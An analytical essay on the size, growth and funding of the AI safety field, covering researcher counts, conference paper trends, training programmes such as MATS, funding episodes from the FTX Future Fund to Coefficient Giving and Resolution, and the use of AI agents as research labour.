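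Another sign that McAleese missed people comes from 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, which reports that nearly 1,000 people who took courses from the training organisation BlueDot Impact now have full-time jobs in AI safety. That is almost as many as he found in the whole field, technical and non-technical together. Either BlueDot defines such jobs generously, or the field is much larger than his list, or both.

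The list overcounts alignment researchers, however, because it includes people who run training programmes and shared offices, and about 100 who test models for dangerous abilities. Only eight people worked at active groups in the category McAleese called agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goals and decisions. Another four worked at a centre for theoretical research. If Soares is right that theory is the slowest part of alignment, about 2% of the people on the list were working on that part.

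Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate by Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run training programmes, that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows this year. A field of 600 people that grows by 26% a year adds about 160, or one for every dozen fellows. Even allowing for people who do more than one fellowship, either the field is now growing much faster than that or most fellows will not find full-time research posts in it.

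### Why the number of papers is growing faster

In 2026 a small team used a language model to classify every paper accepted since 2019 by three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, based on its title and abstract. The model classed 2,328 of the 55,794 papers as AI safety. The number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, though the 2026 figure doesn't yet include NeurIPS. Their share of each year's accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%.

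| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's curve for technical FTEs | 2010–2025 | 21% | 12 years |
| McAleese's two totals for technical FTEs | 2022–2025 | 26% | 10 years |
| 80,000 Hours' rough totals, technical and non-technical | 2017–2025 | 54% | 5 years |
| Safety papers at three conferences | 2019–2026 | 96% | 3.4 years |

Between 2022 and 2025, while McAleese's headcount doubled, the yearly number of safety papers rose from 48 to 744.

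Much of the difference comes from people outside the organisations he counted. The team checked papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found such links in five of the nine papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text it could get. A university researcher who spends three months on a safety paper adds one paper but at most a quarter of an FTE, and a count of staff at safety organisations would leave that researcher out entirely.

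This can't be the whole explanation, since papers with links to the safety field also increased thirtyfold. The conferences now accept over four times as many papers as in 2019. Safety researchers used to publish much of their work as blog posts, and some have probably switched to conferences. Problems that had seemed obscure also became ordinary once chatbots were popular products. A paper on how to stop a chatbot from giving dangerous answers counts as a safety paper by this definition, whether or not the people who wrote it think of themselves as safety researchers.

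The largest topic was interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model, with 657 papers. Another 457 were about training models to behave as intended, and nearly 800 were about either attacks on models or defences against them. Only 34 were about models that scheme or deceive, 27 about agent foundations, and 9 about control, which means limiting the harm a model could do if it were misaligned. The team did not score how much each paper might reduce the risk of catastrophe, because language models did this badly and people sometimes disagreed.

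These figures are good evidence that machine-learning researchers will move into safety quickly, often without money from safety funders, when the problem is close to what they already do. They are much weaker evidence that more work is being done on the problems that worry Yudkowsky and Soares most.

### From first interest to useful work

The best-documented training programme is MATS, a fellowship with offices in Berkeley and London. Fellows spend 12 weeks on research with an experienced mentor and can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding. MATS has taken 446 fellows in four years. It is now expanding, and its job advertisement for a *Program Talent Manager* mentions at least three cohorts a year with more than 100 fellows each.

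About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in MATS' summer 2026 cohort, according to its own analysis of admissions. About 80% of MATS alumni now work in AI safety or security. One person who looked up more than 600 alumni of nine programmes found a similar share, though he relied on his own informal judgement of who counted as working in the field.

Neither figure shows how many would have entered the field anyway. Of the 123 alumni who answered a 2025 survey, 32 credited MATS with improving their skills and 30 with strengthening their CV. Better skills make someone a more useful researcher, but a better CV may only help them get a post that an equally good candidate would otherwise have taken. MATS treats the survey results as an upper bound on its effect, because successful alumni are more likely to reply. In an earlier MATS survey, 10% of alumni thought the programme had brought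 their publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% by one to six months.

Each fellow receives $15,000 and a $12,000 budget for computing power, or $27,000 before housing, meals, staff and mentors' time. If 80% stay in the field, the cost is at least $34,000 for each researcher who stays. If half of those would have entered the field anyway, the cost is at least $68,000 per additional researcher. This is cheap compared with paying a researcher for several years, so training costs are unlikely to be what keeps the field small.

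How long a newcomer to alignment research takes to become useful depends mainly on the skills they already have. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, written by a grant-maker at Coefficient Giving, collects several career stories from the field. The founder of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, was given a book about superintelligence in his first week at university in 2015. He took degrees in cognitive science, computer science and machine learning to prepare, began safety research in 2022 and started Apollo after a MATS fellowship in 2023. Another person had already learned practical machine learning at college when a safety organisation offered him a teaching job on a training course. He had three weeks to learn the material, and the job led to a research internship.

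Someone who can already train models probably needs about six months to read, apply and wait, three months for a fellowship, and another 6 to 12 months of supported research. They may produce useful results before they find a permanent job. Of 36 fellows who stayed on after one 2024 programme, MATS found that 75% had published something and 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months of finishing. A reasonable guess is therefore one to two years for people who can already train models, and four to eight for those who have yet to start a degree. If AGI arrives around 2032, most people who have yet to start a degree will be too late.

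Some people think even the first group has barely enough time. In the discussion that followed *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, one reader who expected AI to outperform top experts by 2028 said they would already put less effort into the earliest stages of recruitment. Another replied that people don't need five years of research experience to contribute, especially now that AI models can fill gaps in their knowledge.

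### What people in the field say is scarce

The surveys on this question are small. In 2023, Justen, Base and Li sent a survey to 54 AI safety experts, and 19 replied. They most wanted more information security experts, followed by machine-learning academics and promising doctoral students. When asked what was going badly, different respondents mentioned too much funding, too little time and too much unhelpful research.

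MATS's *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), based on 31 interviews with employers, found that AI companies wanted experienced people to work through a backlog of experiments. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that the main limit on growth was a lack of senior researchers who could supervise others. Organisations with money to hire still turned down promising beginners because nobody had time to train them. They looked instead for people who needed little supervision, which makes it harder for beginners to get the experience they need to become supervisors.

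A simple model shows how much this could slow the field. Suppose each supervisor trains two recruits a year, 80% of them stay, and a quarter of those who stay can supervise others three years later. (Only the 80% comes from data.) Each supervisor then produces 0.4 new supervisors a year after a three-year delay. If nobody leaves, the growth rate $g$ settles where

$$g = 0.4\,e^{-3g}.$$

The solution is growth of about 24% a year. This is close to the growth in McAleese's counts, but the inputs are invented, so the match proves nothing. Cutting the delay to one year raises growth to about 35%, and doubling the number of recruits per supervisor raises it to about 37%. With either change, the field would still take more than seven years to grow tenfold. It could grow faster by recruiting supervisors who learned to do research elsewhere.

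Experienced people want to join AI safety, though not all of them are researchers. *New talent is coming to AI safety* is based on 25 interviews, 18 with professionals trying to enter the field and 7 with employers and recruiters. One organisation had 670 applicants for a single post, and another employer regularly saw at least 20 per round who immediately looked qualified, yet posts stayed empty for months. One candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Employers had reason to be cautious, because some candidates with impressive CVs did badly in work trials. But most of the 18 professionals came forward after reading an earlier article on the subject, and people who found a job easily had less reason to do so.

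At a gathering of leaders in the field in February 2026, participants broadly agreed in their memos that the field was limited by a shortage of people, not money. In a survey of the participants, only 15% put technical safety research among the areas that most needed significantly more resources, placing it tenth out of 14 options, well behind advocacy and policy. The organisers had largely invited people with similar views, so the survey is weak evidence about the field as a whole. But it suggests that some people who report a shortage of talent would not put most of the extra talent into alignment.

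Employers can often get more people by paying more, so "people, not money" can also be misleading. 80,000 Hours points out that AI companies can pay staff millions of dollars, which safety organisations can't match. Part of the shortage of senior researchers is therefore a shortage of money to pay them competitively. Higher pay would attract some researchers from work on AI capabilities, but others would only move from one safety organisation to another. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* also warns that grant-makers could take years to distribute new money.

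It is less clear whether the field lacks founders. About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded an organisation, and an April 2026 review of the published evidence found only anecdotes of a shortage. There is better evidence that the field lacks people to run existing organisations. Only about 300 people will train for non-research roles this year, compared with 2,000 for research. One policy institute received thousands of applications for a fellowship, but heard from only a few qualified people when it advertised a job helping to run it.

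There is even less evidence about computing power. Based on a survey of 53 specialists, researchers recommended subsidised access to the most advanced models. But more computing power would not make all of the work possible outside AI companies. MATS concluded that only people inside them can study how to make a company's product safer without making it worse at other tasks.

Others in the field think people who understand the problem are the scarcest resource. On this view, alignment takes a long time to grasp because researchers get so little feedback on whether they are right. The lack of feedback also makes it hard for funders and managers to tell who is making progress, so they can't simply hire more people and keep the best ones.

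### What interested parties can establish

Nearly everyone who reports these shortages would gain from efforts to fix them. MATS, which trains researchers, asks for donations in the same article that describes the shortage of supervisors. Coefficient Giving funds MATS, BlueDot and 80,000 Hours, and it ran its survey of people's careers partly to evaluate its own grants. In 2023, 60% of the 329 respondents listed, among the four biggest influences on their career, a programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving's team funded.

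These people are still reliable witnesses to some things. An employer knows whether a post has been empty for six months and what was wrong with the candidates. Testimony is also more believable when it goes against the speaker's interest. MATS, for example, has good reason to say that the field needs more trainees, but it reports that employers can't absorb the existing ones.

We can't tell from their testimony how many more researchers a given sum would produce, or what would have happened without a programme. The 329 respondents were mostly people who had already entered the field or were likely to, and nobody asked people who attended the same university groups but chose other careers. MATS scores most applicants and has had places for only a few, so it could learn more by using its records to compare the later careers of those who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out, as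 Jacob and Lefgren did for NIH grants.

### Whether more money would bury the good work

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works mainly on theory, argues that a very large sum could leave the field worse off. He would choose no funding over government funding. Asked what would happen if alignment received $100 billion a year, he compared that scenario to cancer research. Cancer drugs fail in clinical trials more often than other drugs, and he found it plausible that a field with a tenth of the money would produce about the same benefits.

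Wentworth worried more about the effect on a field's standards. Researchers decide which ideas succeed by what they cite, teach and fund, so the outcome depends on the typical researcher rather than the best one. If a large increase in funding attracts people whose projects do nothing for alignment, and they come to make up more than 90% of the field, they will judge one another's work by standards that have little to do with solving the problem, and grants will follow those standards. Good researchers will have trouble finding each other, and most newcomers will learn from the wrong people. Cancer research survives this because trials eventually show which drugs work, but alignment has no such test. Wentworth also thought some of the money would speed up AI capabilities, so he expected the overall effect to be harmful and not just disappointing.

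Several people disagreed. One pointed out that France, which has unusually many permanent, publicly funded research posts, had won 13 of 66 Fields Medals, the top prize in mathematics, compared with 15 for the much larger United States. The comparison is weak because mathematicians can check a proof, whereas an alignment paper can contain correct mathematics that has nothing to do with real AI systems. Another said that machine learning is a huge field that still makes progress, and that experimental alignment work gets similar feedback. Wentworth replied that the failures most likely to kill people are those nobody can foresee, so a field that concentrates on problems with good feedback will neglect them.

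Another reply is that when nobody can identify good work in advance, a field finds it by funding more attempts. One critic of Wentworth says funders already choose largely on superficial signs, so spreading money more widely might not be much worse. Even people doing poor research would spend time thinking about the problem and arguing about what better research would look like. Funders could also pay people to study the whole problem before choosing a project, since it is easier to check whether someone has learned a subject than whether their research is good.

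Suppose that funders now support 100 projects, 20 of them useful, and that ten times the money would support 1,000, 50 of them useful. The field would get two and a half times as much useful work, but a reader would have to look through about 20 projects to find a useful one, instead of 5. The extra searching is a minor drawback if people can recognise good work, but if they can't, Wentworth is right to worry that the other 950 projects will set the field's standards.

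The conference papers fit part of Wentworth's prediction, since most are on topics where researchers get quick feedback. But there are now also papers on deception and dangerous abilities, where there were almost none before, so growth has not driven out newer subjects. Wentworth's example of $100 billion is also far more than anyone is proposing. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimates that Western philanthropists give $250–600 million a year to AI safety. His figure is about 170 to 400 times that, so it is a poor guide to what a doubling, or even a tenfold increase, would do.

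### China, where money is the main limit

In China, by contrast, the reported shortage is of funding and jobs. A ChinaTalk article describes meeting plenty of talented people in Beijing who wanted to work on AI safety full-time but had no options beyond poorly funded doctoral programmes and a handful of jobs. One or two of China's 539 billionaires could pay for a sizeable field, but none has done so.

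Two laws passed in 2016 help explain this. The Charity Law puts charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party and favours causes the state already supports, such as health and education. The Overseas NGO Law requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the security authorities. Over the following years, many Chinese non-profits went from getting 80–90% of their money from abroad to getting 80–90% at home. A Western donor therefore can't build up the field in China just by offering more money.

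Safety research in China happens mostly in state-backed institutions and universities. Shanghai AI Lab accounts for about one in ten papers in a database of Chinese research on the safety of advanced AI, but it also builds its own models, so safety research competes with capabilities work for resources. In February 2025, China launched its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes as a network of people who already worked elsewhere, with no staff or budget of its own.

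The claim that talent is the scarce resource comes from places where donors have been paying for independent safety research for years. China is a useful check on that claim, because a graduate there who wants to spend several years on an idea that neither the government nor an AI company cares about has almost nowhere to do it. But politics in China limits independent organisations as well as their funding, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of money.

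## What funders have done and how fast they moved

Outside China, donors do pay for independent safety research, and the amount they offer has sometimes changed greatly within a year. The best-known case is the Future Fund, part of the charitable foundation of Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX. The fund launched in February 2022 and planned to distribute at least $100 million, and perhaps $1 billion, that year, according to EA Forum's *Future Fund*. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Only about $20 million of this was for AI, and the rest went to causes such as preventing pandemics and building the effective altruism movement.

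The fund moved quickly partly because it let outsiders choose most of its grants. It gave more than 100 of them budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours. Its own staff chose fewer but larger grants, which made up more than half of the money.

The FTX Future Fund's money stopped even faster than it had started. FTX collapsed in November, and the fund's staff resigned on the 10th (Fortune, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, 2022). They wrote that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably fail to honour many existing commitments. Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, described researchers at leading universities who never got the money they were counting on, and others who were trying to return it before anyone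 could order them to. One Cambridge student dropped out after a grant fell through.

Grantees who had received their money couldn't be sure of keeping it. The managers of the bankrupt company asked charities to return donations, and recovered about $70 million from more than 50 of them without going to court, according to Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report*. That total covers all of FTX's donations, not only those for AI. Many people who had received less than $50,000 also got letters asking for it back. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that the deadline for new claims passed in November 2024. By then, grantees had faced two years of legal uncertainty over money from a fund that operated for nine months.

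Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, responded to the collapse by pausing most new funding for longtermist work, which aims to improve the distant future and included AI safety. It kept its existing commitments and still made some urgent grants. It also invited applications from people who had lost Future Fund money, and later gave $753,162 to support individual grantees' career transitions. The pause ended on 30 January 2023, according to a list of related posts in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*. The failure of one funder therefore slowed grants from another for more than two months, while grantees needed alternative funding.

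Fast funding is worth much less if nobody can rely on it. A fund that lasts nine months can pay to train someone and then close before they produce anything. That is an even more abrupt change than young researchers faced when the NIH's budget stopped growing.

### The computing power OpenAI promised

A solvent AI company can still withdraw resources from safety research. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised to spend "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" on this work. Less than a year later, both of the team's leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team, which had about 25 members left. Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) spoke to about six people who knew the team's work, and all of them said it had never received anything close to 20%.

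OpenAI divided up its computing power every quarter, and the team's share was far smaller than the promise implied. Executives routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between these reviews. The team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. Five of Kahn's sources thought the problem got worse after November 2023, when one of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, and Sutskever no longer had the influence to argue for the team's share. Another source thought the problem had existed from the start.

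Nobody told the team whether to expect 20% every year, 5% every year, or very little until the fourth year. The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI could have kept it by giving the team a steady 5% of that amount each year. If the company's total had doubled annually, the team's share of OpenAI's computing power would then have fallen to about 0.6% by the fourth year.

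OpenAI told US senators in a letter in the summer of 2024 that it would continue to uphold its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). "Safety-related research" is much broader than the problem the team worked on, so OpenAI could meet the target without devoting computing resources to the work it had originally announced. The four years end in July 2027, and outsiders may never know whether OpenAI met the target because there is no agreed way of counting those resources.

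Gan's model of a company that moves computing power into safety research relies on companies being able to do this quickly. OpenAI's case suggests that they can move it out just as quickly, especially when safety research loses its most senior supporter. People who expect developers to solve alignment by themselves need a reason to think safety research will keep its share of computing power when product launches compete for it. OpenAI's case shows that an announcement is poor evidence of spending, though a single case from 2023 and 2024 doesn't show how much developers spend now.

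### Eight hundred applications for sixty grants

The UK government has moved more slowly than the Future Fund did. Its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million from a coalition of governments, charities and companies. By February 2026 new partners had increased the total to £27 million, and the institute had announced its first 60 grants. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Reviewers shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and then chose 60.

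There were about 13 applications for every grant, but that doesn't mean the field could absorb 13 times as much money. People apply whether or not their projects are any good, and they apply more often when it's easy. The Future Fund's 2022 open call had a deliberately simple application process and received about 25 applications for every grant.

The shortlist is a better guide to how much money the round could have used. The average grant was about £450,000, so funding the other 41 shortlisted projects would have cost roughly £18 million more. The round could therefore have used up to about £45 million, or 1.7 times what it had. The true figure could be lower if expert reviewers found serious faults in some of the 41, or higher if the institute kept the shortlist short because it knew how little money it had.

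Money was clearly the limit for some projects. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the new funding, and OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains that this let the fund support more of the projects reviewers had already checked. At the average grant size, that pays for about 12 projects. All the money that arrived after the launch pays for about 27, so without it the fund would have supported around 33 projects instead of 60.

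It is harder to tell how much new alignment research the grants produced, since some winners would have done similar work anyway. But the winners include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives shape behaviour, and they presumably had plenty of other work they could have done. No grant was larger than £1 million, which is cheap compared with the extra $1 million a year that Myers estimates the NIH had to pay to redirect a scientist.

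When UK AISI announced the winners, it said that applications for the next round would open in the summer of 2026. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, however, applications are now closed and the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme this year, although it expects to offer other academic grants. The notice gives no reason, but several members of the team that ran the fund, including the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, have moved to a new non-profit called Resolution, so a staff shortage is a plausible explanation.

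### Coefficient Giving's expansion

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. ChinaTalk estimated that Western philanthropists give $250–600 million a year to AI safety in total, so Coefficient Giving alone may now be committing more than the top of that range.

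In March 2026 Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. He explained that helping to create new organisations takes more staff time per dollar than expanding old ones, and that he would accept slower growth in 2026 if it allowed more in 2027 and 2028. Two months later the organisation expected to give about $1 billion to AI work in 2026, which its leaders had not foreseen. If a funder can be this wrong about its own spending within the same year, outsiders' forecasts need a very wide margin of error.

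The increase followed changes to how Coefficient Giving makes decisions. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grant-maker who investigated it. Investigations are shorter, and staff skip some steps that used to cause delays, especially when a proposal is clearly good enough. Twelve days after first speaking to Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, they approved $10 million for the institute he founded, which will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Staff also encourage their best grantees to request bigger budgets, including for salaries and computing power. Most of the grants over $20 million that Coefficient Giving has ever made to reduce global catastrophic risks date from this year.

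At its fastest, AI safety grantmaking is now nearly as quick as the wartime research agency, which could review a proposal within a week. For the fastest grants, approval is no longer the slowest step between a donor's decision and a safer AI system. Speeding it up further could save at most a few weeks, while hiring and training researchers can take a year or two.

Many of the grants also last several years, so the amount committed is larger than the amount spent in any one year. Coefficient Giving's grant-makers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to limit the harm that misaligned models could do. Epoch AI is to receive $68 million over three years, and the training organisation Kairos has raised $50 million for two years. Together these grants total about $188 million, or about $83 million a year. If the rest of the $1 billion lasts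 as long on average, the full sum will pay for roughly $440 million of work a year.

All of these figures measure inputs to the field rather than results. Organisations that received the largest grants this summer are still hiring, so it will probably be 2028 or later before anyone can judge whether the money has made AI systems safer. It should be possible to judge the 2025 grants sooner. That year, Coefficient Giving's technical safety team, whose grants are included in the totals above, increased its giving from $46 million to $157 million, spread over more than 200 grants.

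### Why money now might be worth more than money later

Coefficient Giving wants to move quickly mainly because many experts now expect transformative AI within a few years and because a lot of new charitable money may arrive soon, partly from people who own shares in AI companies. Organisations need time to expand, hire and plan, so Coefficient Giving argues that money they receive today is worth more than money they would receive in two years.

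Suppose an organisation has 10 staff, can at most double in a year, and has enough useful work for 80 people. If it gets the money now, it can have 20 staff in the first year, 40 in the second and 80 from then on, for a total of 380 staff-years over six years. If the money arrives two years later, it stays at 10 staff until then and the total is 240. A donor who invested the money at 8.5% a year during the delay would have 18% more to give, but because the organisation can't grow any faster, no amount of money could make up the lost 140 staff-years within the six years.

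The argument depends on the organisation being able to grow now. If no suitable people are available, money given early goes unspent for now. The argument is also weaker for the field as a whole than for a single organisation. Kairos doubled in size in six months and plans to double again in the next six, while Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity. McAleese's figures suggest that the technical field grew by about 26% a year. These figures can all be right if the field's growth has sped up since his count, or if growing organisations hire people away from others.

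MATS is an example of early funding that took years to have its full effect. Berger describes a first grant of $250,000 in 2019, when the future programme was a side project of some students at Stanford. The first cohort had only five fellows. A hundred times as much money in 2019 probably would not have created today's programme by 2020, because there were too few mentors. Berger chose an example that had worked, so we can't infer from it how often small early grants produce results.

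He also concedes that the organisation's technical work had a "slow start". A shortage of talent and clear ideas about what to do limited its early AI giving. By early 2025 its technical team had concluded that more capable models were making experiments easier, and that the main limits were now funding and talent. If that is correct, critics are right that slow grant-making was doing real harm by then, but a much larger budget in 2016 might have achieved very little.

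Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund three times, describes a similar change there in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025). He struggled to find worthy applications in 2021, but found plenty in 2024 and even more in 2025, many of them from organisations that were outgrowing the fund's ability to support them. This is one person's judgement, and he admits that he didn't have time to investigate every promising applicant. Still, it suggests that the field's capacity to use money well had grown a lot before the largest sums arrived.

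### Money that waits for grant-makers

Coefficient Giving says its work is limited mainly by staff time. A new chief of staff wrote that some of the opportunities the team couldn't pursue were painful to leave. In May 2026 it was trying to recruit grant-makers, and its *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimated that each would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and possibly more than $100 million. For each grant-maker it failed to hire, that money would usually go unspent for another year. It had extended the application deadline because too few people had applied, and had closed an open request for proposals to give staff time to look for founders.

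A reader who had sometimes chosen grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found this puzzling. He could immediately name five organisations that he thought could each put another $10 million to good use. The fund hires people temporarily, and they move millions of dollars to groups like these within a month or two. He argued that if this approach works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same, and if it doesn't, the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop using it.

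Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams, gave several reasons why a good organisation might be short of money. It might be looking for other funders to reduce its dependence on Coefficient Giving. Its extra projects might be useful but fall short of Coefficient Giving's standard. Or it might have grown since its last grant, or be in a queue, and Coefficient Giving's staff might not have had time to investigate. He added that most of the new staff time, at least on his team, would go into working out which projects the field lacked and finding people to start them, which takes far longer than answering applications.

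His reply partly supports the critic. When an organisation is waiting in a queue, a quicker, rougher decision would release money sooner. But when Coefficient Giving has judged a project not good enough, more grant-makers would not change the outcome, because the project falls short of its standard. So not all of the unspent money is evidence of a staff shortage.

Another complaint was that appeals for applicants are too vague, so many able people put effort into applying and are rejected. Muehlhauser replied that his team had hired several people straight from university who did very well, but could hire only a limited number without more experienced managers. MATS reports the same problem in research organisations.

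Coefficient Giving has since set up a programme to find founders, *Project Tailwind*. It invites people to start ambitious AI safety organisations, pays a bounty for successful referrals, and sends out scouts to find candidates. It is especially interested in people who now work at leading AI companies. The programme should help if talented people have ideas but no backing. But if a safety researcher leaves an AI company to run a non-profit, the field has one more organisation and the same number of people.

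### Resolution's $160 million

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far went to Resolution, a non-profit that Irving leads and that first launched as Sequent. Resolution works on theory and on experiments that test it, aiming to give people good reasons to trust an AI system before anyone builds it. It plans to rely heavily on AI systems for this research. Resolution had confirmation of $160 million only six weeks after the first conversation about the grant.

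Of this $160 million, $108 million is a base amount. The other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. This is a sensible way to move fast when nobody knows how quickly an organisation can grow, but it means headline commitments can include money that a grantee may never be able to use.

At launch, Resolution aimed to have the equivalent of 40–80 full-time staff within two years. It named seven founders, including Irving and Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who had given up a permanent university post to work on alignment, and said that more researchers from their previous organisations would join. There seems to be no published count of its hires since then. If it employed 60 people for two years, the base grant alone would be $900,000 per person per year. Even though its salaries are well above what non-profits and universities normally pay,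 much of the money must be for computing power or for later years.

The named founders already worked on alignment, at UK AISI or at Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks learn. Moving them to a new organisation doesn't add alignment researchers, but Resolution argues that it makes them more productive, because results from one line of research can solve problems in another. If separate groups exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, they will have only six chances to build on each other's work, whereas people who share a building can do so every week.

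This suggests that money can shorten some serial work by reducing the waiting between steps. It can't shorten the steps themselves, and using it to expand teams may slow the work, since Brooks observed that large teams spend more time coordinating. Resolution hopes to limit the time spent coordinating by having a handful of research directors each run a largely independent group.

Resolution also admits that it may make things harder for others. Founding teams already struggle to find experienced researchers, and Resolution will compete for the same people. It does not plan to hire anyone who still needs a lot of mentoring. If 20 of its staff would otherwise each have trained two newcomers a year, the field would train 40 fewer people a year unless somebody replaced them. The extra research would probably be worth more than the lost training if the deadline were 2029, but it might not be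 if the deadline were 2045.

### One fortune behind most of the grants

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In late 2025 Forbes India put his personal fortune at $11 billion and the assets of their foundation, Good Ventures, at about another $10 billion. The billion dollars that Coefficient Giving expected to direct from Good Ventures to AI this year is about 5% of that combined total.

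That is well above the 3% that Cook and Corlouer thought funders were spending in 2022, but the figures aren't quite comparable because the couple also give a great deal to other causes, such as global health. If 15% of this fortune is available for AI risk, the share Cook and Corlouer assumed, the AI budget would be about $3.2 billion. A billion dollars would be nearly a third of that, close to the rate their model recommended for a 2030 median. Because the grants last several years, the money will be paid out more slowly than this suggests.

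A field that depends on one couple can lose most of its money if they change their minds. The Future Fund's grantees lost funding after depending on another billionaire, Sam Bankman-Fried, though Good Ventures' money is far more secure than his was because much of it already belongs to a foundation. Even if the funding continues, when one organisation approves most large grants, a researcher whose approach it finds unconvincing may have nowhere else to apply.

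Coefficient Giving is trying to attract other donors and directed more than $200 million of their money in 2025. Much of this went into funds for reducing lead poisoning and promoting economic growth, so it did little to diversify support for AI safety. The organisation also advises dozens of people who fund AI safety, some of whom could give billions. Their money would protect the field if Good Ventures withdrew, but if they all follow Coefficient Giving's advice, it won't do much for researchers the organisation has turned down.

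Some organisations avoid depending on one funder. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, raised over $30 million in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others, and plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. FAR.AI argues in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that having several funders will help it survive changes in any one funder's plans. But applying to several funders takes more of a small organisation's time. Resolution chose to start with Coefficient Giving alone and look for others once it has results.

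Resolution also expects that new money may soon come from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees OpenAI, and from Anthropic's planned sale of shares. How much the foundation does for alignment will depend on how it divides its giving between alignment and other causes, such as health research.

### Ties to AI companies

Funders who want to make AI companies safer often have financial or other links to them. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and by November 2025 his and Tuna's stake was worth about $500 million. They had moved it into a non-profit vehicle earlier that year so that any large return would go to charity. Tuna said the move was also meant to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest.

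The move means that the couple won't get richer if Anthropic does well, which answers the most obvious objection. But their charitable budget still grows with the company's value, so some link remains. A grant-maker who argued that Anthropic should slow down would be arguing for something that could leave less money for future grants. At about $500 million out of more than $20 billion, the stake was probably too small to influence many decisions. The link would be much stronger for donors whose whole fortune came from an AI company.

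The Alignment Project has accepted money from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI says its grant did not influence which projects the fund chose, which is plausible because reviewers were choosing from an existing list. The companies could still have a subtler influence if applicants avoid proposing research that might embarrass a sponsor. Resolution decided not to work inside an AI company partly so it could speak out if it found only evidence that alignment is very hard. It may still need AI companies' permission to use their best models.

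The couple's foundation also gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017, when OpenAI presented itself as a safety-focused laboratory. A reader of Coefficient Giving's appeal for grant-makers thought this grant looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight and called for public reflection on what had gone wrong. The criticism is about judgement rather than profit, since neither the couple nor the foundation owns any of OpenAI. If the grant helped OpenAI build powerful systems sooner, the field may have lost some of the time that funders are now trying to make up. A similar mistake would be easier to make now that two people can approve a grant within two weeks.

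## Experiments on replacing scarce researchers with AI systems

Funders can now approve a grant within weeks, but the organisation that receives it may need a year or two to find and train people. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, could remove much of that delay. An organisation can rent hundreds of them in an afternoon and stop paying the next day. If agents can do good alignment research, organisations can turn funding into research effort almost at once, and the speed of recruitment matters much less.

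### How quickly money becomes AI labour

AI companies already buy research labour this way. In OpenAI's research department, median use of coding agents was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. Before June, the research organisation's agents together ran for less time than its staff worked. By mid-August, OpenAI was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that the figure was 5.7 by November. By contrast, the technical safety field took three years to double, by McAleese's count.

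Running time shows how fast the quantity of AI labour can change and what it costs, but it is a poor measure of useful work, since an agent can run all day and produce nothing of value. In August, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI output a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 a day. A non-profit with 20 researchers would pay about $3 million a year to match the median, or about $35 million to match the heaviest users, which helps to explain the size of Resolution's grant.

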